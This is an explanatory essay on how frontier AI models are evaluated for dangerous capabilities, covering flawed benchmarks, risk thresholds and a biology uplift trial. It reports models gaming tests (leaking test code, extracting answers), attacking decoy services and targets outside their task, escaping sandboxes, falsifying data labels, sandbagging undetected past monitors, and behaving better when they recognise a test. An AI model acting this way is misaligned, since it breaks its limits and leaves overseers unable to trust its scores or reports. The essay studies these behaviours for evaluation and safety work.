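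Tests of dangerous capabilities can have the same faults. CyBench's puzzles come from past competitions, and the Shanghai sandbox gave models unrestricted internet access, so a model could in principle remember a published solution or look one up. This matters less if the scenario's attacker uses known flaws, because the attacker could look them up too. But it makes the score a poor guide to how the model would handle a flaw that nobody has described. OpenAI therefore built a new version of ExploitBench for Astra, using vulnerabilities from the preceding three months. The original had also become saturated, and although a perfect score is reason for caution, it doesn't show how far a model's ability extends beyond the test.

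Another remedy is to keep some of the questions secret. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, mixes public and private prompts to prevent gaming (Vanschoren, 2025, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*). However, outsiders can't check whether a task is broken if they can't see it. Vanschoren also argues that a fixed benchmark may miss unforeseen harmful interactions and that expert adversaries may evade it, so he wants testers to add red-teaming and monitoring after release.

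Testers can also make mistakes when they write up results. Liu and colleagues write that no model got past any of the three firewalls in the February 2026 PACEbench test, but in their results table, three models have a third of the marks for the firewall category. If the text is right, Claude Sonnet 4.5's leading total should be about 0.27 instead of 0.335. If the table is right, the statement that current AI agents universally fail against such defences is wrong, which would be the more serious error for a risk assessment.

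### Cheating

A model can also get a high score by exploiting a weakness in the test. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In some cases, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions, and this code revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

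METR tried to measure the model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a full day. METR published three estimates in June 2026, one for each way of treating the cheating attempts.

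| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Counting the attempts in which the model cheated as failures assumes that it could not have solved those tasks honestly, although it may have cheated only because that was quicker, and counting them as successes assumes that it could have. Discarding them avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

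METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but this test did little to support it.

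Whether cheating on a test counts as evidence of capability depends on which risk the evaluator is assessing. When a model breaks into the grading system, the run is weak evidence of its software engineering ability, but it does show that the model has some skill at breaking into systems and will sometimes do so without being asked. A laboratory that records such runs only as failures loses evidence about cyber offence and loss of control.

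One remedy is to measure cheating directly. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym problems and placed a second flag in the surrounding infrastructure, where a well-behaved model should not look for it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made substantial attacks on this decoy in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort. Astra made none, and solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI cautions that the test covers only two planted services and doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

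METR points out that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat. Testers can therefore state the rules more clearly and rerun the tasks. They also need to read the transcripts, because automatic grading can mark a task as solved when the model cheated.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested. Testers usually detect it by having another model search the written reasoning, or chain of thought, for remarks that this is a test, which misses any awareness the model doesn't put into words. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that the rate of such remarks had risen from 2% to 20.6% over one OpenAI training run.

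In the Astra card, how often the model's reasoning shows awareness of being tested varies with the test. OpenAI had Astra continue 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, with another model simulating the tools' responses. Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage, Astra's rate was 41.1% at a high reasoning effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. GPT-5.5's rate was 27.7% at the lower of these two settings.

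The difference between the two sets of tests is unsurprising, because Apollo's scenarios are designed to tempt a model into misbehaving and can look staged, while OpenAI's simulation starts from real work. To check the simulation's realism, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of real and simulated continuations and asked it to pick the real one. It chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, where 50% would be chance.

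Awareness of being tested does not always make a model behave better. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult simulated hacking tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention internet access, the model attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs. When they forbade it more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected its behavior. The attacks would be less worrying if Astra attacked only targets it correctly believed to be fake. But AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of the environment as simulated before going beyond their instructions.

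OpenAI therefore also looks for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. "Oversight gaming" is the narrower case in which the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. The distinction is useful because a model may mention a grader and then do what it would have done anyway. But another model makes this judgment by reading the reasoning, and OpenAI acknowledges that this does not prove what caused the behaviour.

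### Deliberate underperformance and written reasoning

A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, on a capability test gets the same low score as one that lacks the skill, so undetected sandbagging could lead a developer to wrongly rule out a capability. Testers can look for sandbagging by reading the model's reasoning, comparing its score with its results on harmless tasks that need similar skills, or training it further on the task to see whether its performance jumps suspiciously.

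Reading a model's written reasoning has become a less dependable way to check whether it is making an honest effort on a test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform undetected in tests where OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. These findings show what Astra can do when told to, and OpenAI's other tests suggest that it breaks rules less often than its predecessor. But because Astra has this ability, testers can no longer treat clean-looking reasoning as strong evidence of an honest effort.

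Two changes contribute to this decline in legibility. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. Forkast reports that a measure of this control rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra. Astra can also do much more without written reasoning, and in those cases a monitor can only check the model's actions. The causes are uncertain. Forkast links the less legible reasoning to a change in architecture, while OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain the increase in control.

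*Section 4b*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether a model's reasoning contains hidden information. Anthropic retrained the model on its own written reasoning and, separately, on a paraphrase of it. If the exact wording had carried a hidden code, the paraphrase would have destroyed it and performance should have dropped. The model solved about 86% of a set of mathematics problems in both cases, but only 16% after training with the reasoning left blank. Most of the useful information was therefore in the ordinary meaning of the text.

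This is good evidence that the written reasoning was readable, at least in mathematics, but not that the model wrote down everything that influenced its behaviour. The same summary reports that Anthropic used a model to review 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for signs of sandbagging. Such a review can catch clumsy underperformance, but it will miss a model that performs badly without leaving signs of intent in its reasoning or actions.

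### Does awareness make propensity tests worthless?

Good behaviour in a test is evidence of good tendencies only if a model with bad tendencies would probably have behaved worse. But a model with bad tendencies that recognises the test has a reason to behave well, and if it does, the test cannot distinguish it from a model with good tendencies. In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in only 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo believes that such low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because the model showed high awareness of being tested and the testing period was just three days.

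Testers can measure a model's awareness that it is being tested and partly correct for it. OpenAI did this in its simulation of staff coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than the 73 GPT-5.6 Sol received. When OpenAI counted only the cases in which neither model's reasoning showed signs of awareness, Astra received about 57% fewer. If Astra had merely been behaving well for the test, its advantage should have shrunk when OpenAI removed the cases in which it showed signs of recognising the test.

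The correction is useful but incomplete, because OpenAI could remove only the cases in which a model *expressed* awareness, and Astra has become better at leaving things out of its reasoning. OpenAI's monitor also relied partly on the written reasoning to flag misbehaviour, so some of the apparent improvement could come from less revealing reasoning instead of better behaviour. This probably does not explain all of the improvement, because serious flags cover actions such as deleting data without approval or disabling monitoring, and OpenAI's evaluations suggest that highly destructive actions are usually visible without the reasoning.

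Testers who can access a model's internal activity can also suppress the patterns associated with recognising a test, then repeat the test. If the model behaves worse, its awareness of being tested probably improved the original result. This method does not depend on what the model writes, but suppressing the patterns may also change other things about the model. Outside testers with access only to the public interface cannot use this method.

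Awareness does not make these tests worthless. Bad results are still informative when a model suspects it is being tested, particularly if it has previously mistaken real systems for simulated ones. Good results deserve less weight, and how much less depends on how often the model recognised the test and how much of its reasoning testers could read. Readers cannot judge a low reported rate of misbehaviour without these two figures.

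METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour and would probably also detect something worse. METR would be more concerned if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, since the models might have learned to hide them. Astra, released about two months later, does show fewer. METR thinks a conventional test before release cannot settle whether such an improvement is real, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

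## When does a score mean that a line has been crossed?

Even when everyone accepts a model's score, deciding what to do with the model requires comparing that score with a limit. Frameworks express limits as benchmark scores, descriptions of what a model can do, or levels of risk. The same test results can exceed one kind of limit but not another.

### Scores, capabilities and levels of risk

A benchmark limit is a set score on a particular test, such as the share of hacking puzzles a model solves. Anyone who can run the test can check the result, and a developer that set the limit in advance can't easily explain away a result that crosses it. But the limit doesn't show why that score would be dangerous, and its meaning changes when testers change the tasks, the tools or the number of attempts.

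OpenAI has proposed limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities, using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of ten, and lower is better. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity values and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code, so a numerical limit loses much of its purpose.

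A capability limit describes the dangerous ability in words. OpenAI's framework has two such limits for cybersecurity, High and Critical. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), a model with tools reaches Critical, the higher one, if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown software flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them, with no human involved. The second is to plan and run a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

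This wording describes the danger directly and remains usable when a benchmark goes out of date. It also leaves OpenAI to judge how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a system must be to count as "hardened". GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on one exploit benchmark and 42.4% on another, and a reader can't tell from the definition which score should count.

A risk limit takes into account a model's capabilities, its tendencies, its safeguards and who can use it. Anthropic assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour in this way. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, raised the estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low", a change that a capability benchmark would not have shown. The company made this change because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had left it less certain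 of its earlier judgment.

But such broad labels hide large differences. Anthropic has tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.1 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 21% of scenarios, and its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk "low" for both models.

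### The Shanghai cyber limits

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow lines for cyber offence are benchmark limits. The laboratory converts each result into a "safety score", which is one minus the success rate, and a model crosses a line by scoring below it. In July 2025, the laboratory set the yellow line at 0.6 on CyBench, the 40 hacking puzzles, and 0.5 on PACEbench, its own, more realistic test. A model therefore enters the yellow zone if it solves more than 40% of the CyBench puzzles (at least 17) or earns more than half the marks on PACEbench.

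The best model on CyBench, DeepSeek-R1-0528, solved ten puzzles, for a safety score of 0.75. That looks comfortably safe, but forty puzzles are a small sample. The Wilson interval is a standard way to put a margin of error around a proportion. If p is the observed success rate, n the number of puzzles and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

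With p = 0.25 and n = 40, this becomes:

(0.250 + 0.048 ± 0.143) / 1.096 = 0.272 ± 0.130

The interval runs from 14.2% to 40.2%, so its upper end just reaches the yellow line.

The formula assumes that the forty puzzles are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones and that success on one puzzle is independent of success on the others. Neither assumption is quite true. The puzzles come from only four competitions, and a model that fails one may fail others of the same type for the same reason, which would increase the real uncertainty. On the other hand, DeepSeek-R1 had the best of 21 results (three of the 18 models ran in two modes), and the best of many noisy scores is usually due in part to luck. The result also depends on the choice of formula. A simpler one, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives an upper end of 38.4%, which is below the line.

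A difference of 0.2 percentage points doesn't matter much. A model that could solve 40% of such puzzles would solve ten or fewer out of forty only about 3.5% of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation for DeepSeek-R1's score. Weak elicitation is a more serious concern, because the laboratory gave each model only one short run at each puzzle. The interval doesn't account for what the model could do with more time or better tools.

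Testers can deal with sampling error by adding a safety margin. Suppose the laboratory required the whole 95% interval to stay below 40%. A model that solved nine puzzles would pass, because its interval ends at 37.5%, but a model that solved ten would not. The warning would come at ten puzzles instead of 17, and DeepSeek-R1 would have been in the yellow zone. A larger test needs a smaller margin. With 400 puzzles and the same 25% success rate, the interval would run from about 21% to 29%. Neither margin would cover weak elicitation, so testers need a further allowance for it.

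PACEbench needs a different check because its total is a weighted score over up to five attempts, so the Wilson formula doesn't apply. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 41.7%, about eight points below the 50% line. If the scenarios within each category count equally, which fits the published totals, solving three more single-flaw scenarios or bypassing one more firewall would have taken it over the line. Yet a model that completed the full attack chain and all nine single-flaw scenarios would score exactly 50% and trigger no warning, which is a serious weakness in a limit for autonomous attacks.

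### What justifies 0.6?

The laboratory writes that it based the two lines on its "empirical evaluation results". It doesn't explain why a model with a 40% success rate would give an attacker dangerous help and one with a 30% rate would not. All the tested models scored on the safe side of the lines. The laboratory describes the lines as a preliminary reference and asks for a more comprehensive analysis.

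A line just above the best current score is somewhat useful for drawing attention to the next big improvement. But it measures improvement over the models of mid-2025, which may have little to do with how much harm a model could cause. A line based on difficulty would be easier to interpret. CyBench records how long the first human team took to solve each puzzle. Nearly all the puzzles the models solved had taken that team less than 11 minutes, and the exceptions had taken 42 and 132 minutes. A line such as "solves most puzzles that take a professional team an hour" would at least specify a level of skill, although someone would still have to show that attackers lack this skill.

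The laboratory's chapter on cyber offence is also more cautious than its summary. The laboratory states in the summary that no model crossed the yellow line, but adds in the chapter that it cannot rule out that frontier models have crossed it, and recommends stronger safeguards for models that approach the limit. The two statements are compatible if the first is about scores and the second about real capability, but someone who reads only the summary will miss the caveat.

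The laboratory gives no number for the red line, which marks an AI system that can cause real-world destruction through cyber attacks. It considers existing benchmarks too narrow and unrealistic to test for this, and calls for simulations that closely resemble critical infrastructure, with cybersecurity professionals making the final judgment. It still reports that no model crossed the red line, but the evidence is indirect. Every model failed to get through a short chain of machines in a sandbox, so none was likely to be able to bring down a power grid. That inference was reasonable in July 2025, but it will no longer hold once a model succeeds at the easier task.

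### How the limits aged

In February 2026, Liu and colleagues ran ten newer models on an enlarged PACEbench. The best total was 0.335, below the July record of 0.417, but the two aren't comparable because the tasks and weights had changed. Applying July's category weights to the published February marks raises the best total to about 0.38, so the new weights alone lowered it by about 0.04, roughly half the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score and the yellow line in July. Liu and colleagues set no cyber limit for the new version and give no CyBench scores for the newer models, so readers can't tell which zone those models would fall into.

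Liu and colleagues again found no model that could complete a full attack chain. Later in 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated network attack. This doesn't show that the model could attack a real power grid, but the indirect argument about the red line no longer applies to it.

On 1 September 2026, less than 14 months after the Shanghai laboratory finished its first round of tests, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A limit of 17 competition puzzles is of little use for identifying such a model, because much weaker models would cross it too.

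### How a rule-out works

Most safety conclusions from capability tests rest on the same argument: a model with the dangerous capability would pass the test, this model failed, so it lacks the capability. The argument is valid, but its first premise may be false. A capable model might fail because of poor prompting, a short time limit, a broken task or deliberate underperformance.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that analysts give a model a 20% chance of having the capability before the test, and that a model without the capability fails the test 90% of the time. The table shows the chance that the model has the capability, given that it failed.

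| Quality of the test | Chance that a capable model fails | Remaining chance of the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Strong elicitation | 5% | 1.4% |
| Weak elicitation | 50% | 12% |

The first figure comes from dividing the chance of a capable model that fails by the chance of any model that fails:

(0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.014

Both models fail, but only the first model's result comes close to a rule-out. Readers can't tell the two cases apart if a report gives the score without evidence about elicitation.

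Once models pass a proxy test and it saturates, analysts can no longer use it to rule out the dangerous capability, but a pass doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. Proxy tests are usually easier than the activity they stand for, so a model can pass the test and still be unable to do the real thing. If 99% of capable models and 95% of incapable ones pass, a pass raises the analysts' estimate that a model is capable only from 20% to 21%.

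The Shanghai laboratory was already near this point in biology in July 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini found 45.1% of the planted errors in laboratory protocols and Claude Sonnet 4 found 44.6%, compared with 38.4% for human experts. On the other protocol test, the best model scored 76.9% and experts 79%. The laboratory could hardly argue that models were too weak to help, and it had no study with people to show how much they would help, so "cannot rule out" accurately described its evidence.

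Cyber tests are now in a similar position. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test measures how many of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities a model can find again. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. For now, the test can still rank the two models, but neither score could support a claim that a model is bad at finding flaws.

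Open-ended work has no such ceiling. A Mozilla engineer reported that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in searches for new flaws in the company's Firefox browser. This is one partner's experience, from coverage of the model's launch, so it can't replace a controlled test. But it is closer to what OpenAI's Critical definition describes than a gain of a few points on a test of known flaws.

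### What "cannot rule out" commits a developer to

What a developer must do when a line is crossed depends on its framework, and some frameworks require much more than others. The Shanghai laboratory could only recommend safeguards, because it had not developed any of the models.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described "preliminary evidence" that the company's model Astra might meet the Critical threshold in its rules, along with work to strengthen monitoring, alignment and security. Two weeks later, after more evaluations, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. It had therefore begun strengthening its safeguards while it was still unsure.

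Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's rules for the Critical threshold require safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. They also call for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began rewriting its Preparedness Framework after Astra neared the threshold, and that its new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. A framework written before such models existed may well need revision. But if a company can revise a limit just as a model reaches it, readers need to see the old wording, the new wording, and whether the model crosses the limit under each.

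Anthropic made a closer call on chemical and biological weapons, for which it has two capability thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in practice replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It gave Fable 5.1, the public version, the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

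An uncertain rule-out is easier to accept when safeguards are already strict, as they are for Fable's public users. The uncertainty matters more for the vetted organisations that use Mythos, which has fewer restrictions, and if somebody steals the model. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic records that it updated its thresholds for new chemical and biological weapons and for automated AI research, so "below the threshold" may not mean the same thing in September as it did in the spring.

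### A threshold crossed by forecast

Anthropic's threshold for AI research concerns AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The decisions of autumn 2026 show how hard this threshold is to apply, even though a doubling sounds easier to measure than "rare expert talent".

In the Mythos 5.1 card of 1 September, Anthropic judged that the model was well below the ability of its human researchers and that any acceleration was in line with current trends. According to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the Claude Opus 5.5 card later that month. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) On 5 November, METR published the findings of an 11-week investigation inside the company. According to The Indian Express'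 *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The threshold of 2 is well inside that interval, so we can't tell from the measurement whether Anthropic has crossed it. METR also attributes most of the acceleration to AI, but not all of it. If AI accounted for two-thirds of the extra progress, AI alone would have sped progress up by a factor of 1 + (0.9 × 2/3), or 1.6. At the top of the interval, the same share would give a factor of 2.2. Deciding whether the threshold has been crossed therefore requires an estimate of how much progress people would have made without AI, which can't be obtained from a benchmark score.

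The choice of models also matters. METR included models that Anthropic had trained but not released. Mowshowitz points out that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, when Mythos arrived, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The internal models make that argument hard to defend. Other measures give very different numbers. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. If that were true of all the work involved in building a model, progress should have sped up by far more than a factor of two.

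METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded from the investigation and Anthropic's policy that the company already appeared to have crossed the threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. He also acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot, which makes METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his reply.

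In its card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. On 10 November, in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock-market listing, it declared that the company had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes Anthropic as saying that the decision rests on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed from current models. Zinner notes that the verdicts can both be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, was more critical, and discussed the card's treatment of this risk under a heading that complains of being "gaslit".

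Zinner's reading is sound, but it exposes a problem with judging one model at a time. A company can speed up its research through many models, tools and habits, none of which crosses a line alone, so a company-wide verdict suits this risk better. Relying on a forecast also makes sense for a danger that grows quickly, because evidence from released models arrives late. But outsiders can't check a forecast about unreleased models the way they can check a score.

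Readers also learn little from a declaration that the threshold has been met unless they know what Anthropic must do next. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin objects that version 3 of Anthropic's policy gave up the company's unilateral commitment to slow or stop development when it can't show that risks are under control. If he is right, the declaration serves more to warn investors and the public than to slow development.

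### Does precaution dull the signal?

A precautionary designation treats a model as if it had crossed a limit because the developer can't show that it hasn't. The case for it rests on the unequal cost of the two possible mistakes. Let c be the cost of adding safeguards, L the harm they would prevent if the model is dangerous, and p the chance that it is. Adding them is worthwhile when:

p > c / L

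If the harm would be 50 times as costly as the safeguards, the developer should adopt the safeguards at any probability above 2%. In the invented example above, the well-elicited test left a 1.4% chance, which is below that threshold, while the weak test left 12%, which is well above it. A developer that wants to avoid paying for safeguards can therefore invest in better tests instead.

As a precaution, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a "wider safety margin" in cybersecurity and accepted that its filters would block some harmless requests. Two months later, in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. If so, many of the earlier blocks probably stopped legitimate work, although the company could only narrow the margin once it had better filters.

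Another objection is that a warning given for every new model stops being informative. The Critical label already distinguishes less between products than it did. OpenAI first applied it to Astra, and by late October it had released GPT-6.1 Terra, which also meets the threshold, to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users at a tenth of Astra's price per token. Meanwhile, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company held back a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Customers can't tell from the label alone whether a model is safe to use or will be on sale.

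This is a weak argument against precaution, though, because OpenAI concluded that both Astra and Terra actually meet the threshold. The label became common because more models have the capability, and withholding it from Terra to keep it rare would have misclassified the model. Readers now need the developer's verdict on the safeguards as well as on capability.

The objection is stronger when a developer stays at "cannot rule out" indefinitely, because the phrase can then replace the harder test that would settle the question. OpenAI replaced its doubt about Astra with a finding within weeks. But the Shanghai laboratory wrote in July 2025 that it could not rule out the yellow zone for biology and chemistry, then left both out of its February 2026 update. A precautionary designation is much more useful if the developer also names the evidence that would resolve it and sets a deadline for seeking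 that evidence.

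## How much harm does a measured capability imply?

The risk from a model depends on its capabilities and on how many people try to cause harm with it, how often they try, what else stops them and how much damage they do when they succeed. A weaker model that thousands of people use against small businesses may cause more harm than one that solves every hacking puzzle but that few criminals can get hold of. As *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out, capability tests alone can't measure risk, and developers have little guidance on how to combine test results with these other factors.

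Researchers have tried to close this gap with uplift studies and risk models. Uplift studies compare people working with and without an AI model. Risk models estimate the remaining factors, mostly from expert judgment, and multiply them to get an expected loss.

### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest randomised trial of uplift in a biology laboratory, which the non-profit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

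Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Three tasks formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

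Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

Nine successes are too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate the internet-only group achieved, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial found no significant difference, but that is weak evidence that the models gave no help.

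The results for individual tasks are more informative. In cell culture, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% to 62.5%) and significant. Participants with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. This lead matters because a real attacker could keep working after the eight weeks allowed in the study.

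The researchers then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that people with AI succeed at a typical task 1.42 times as often as people without it, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%. The 1.42 figure is probably the trial's most useful single estimate, but it deserves less weight than a planned result would, because the researchers turned to this model after low completion rates had weakened the planned analysis. If the model is right, AI of mid-2025 probably didn't triple a novice's chances at a typical task, since the interval's upper end is below 3.

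### Why benchmarks suggested a larger effect

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), which had a researcher on the laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that across eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The laboratory trial measured the completion of physical tasks instead, but it is striking that its interval doesn't overlap with this one.

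Some of the gap arises because novices use models less effectively than they could. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions, experts averaged 22%, novices with models scored 28%, and the latest models scored between 55% and 61% by themselves. A benchmark that tests the model alone therefore overstates what a novice can do with it. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, although neither uploading images nor heavier use predicted success in cell culture.

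Two competing explanations for the rest of the gap have different implications for newer models. Laboratory work may depend on tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that text conveys badly. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits this account. If it is correct, better models may help novices only slowly. Alternatively, the models may have given bad advice. Hong and colleagues found that the models often proposed the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and that people with models requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones.

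The pattern across tasks favours the second explanation. Cell culture depends heavily on technique, yet more than half of the people without models managed it. Assembling DNA requires more planning and analysis, and far fewer people succeeded at it than the researchers had expected. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), an analysis of the participants' transcripts by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the think-tank RAND, confirmed that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. It also describes a mid-2025 model that recommended the wrong DNA fragments and assembly method, and a 2026 model that recommended the right ones.

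If bad advice was the main obstacle, the trial's result is already out of date. But better advice doesn't show that novices would act on it successfully, and nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. The estimate of 1.42 applies to models from mid-2025, so a report on a current model can't use it to rule out substantial uplift.

The trial also covered only part of a threat scenario. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them, so success would not have shown that a participant could do the whole job unaided. But the trial included no experts. A team of trained biologists could recognise bad advice and ask better questions, and might gain more from a model than a novice does. METR expects trials with such teams to be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research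 is difficult to define.

Time is another constraint. The trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR therefore proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the faster benchmark tests are still accurate. This would work for a model that a company can restrict later if a trial goes badly, but not for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall it after release.

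### From uplift to the chance of an outbreak

Even a perfect trial wouldn't show how much uplift adds to the chance of a disaster. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people this question in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. Before the trial's results came out, the median respondent expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the group with models to complete the core sequence. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, but they too expected a benefit that the trial didn't find.

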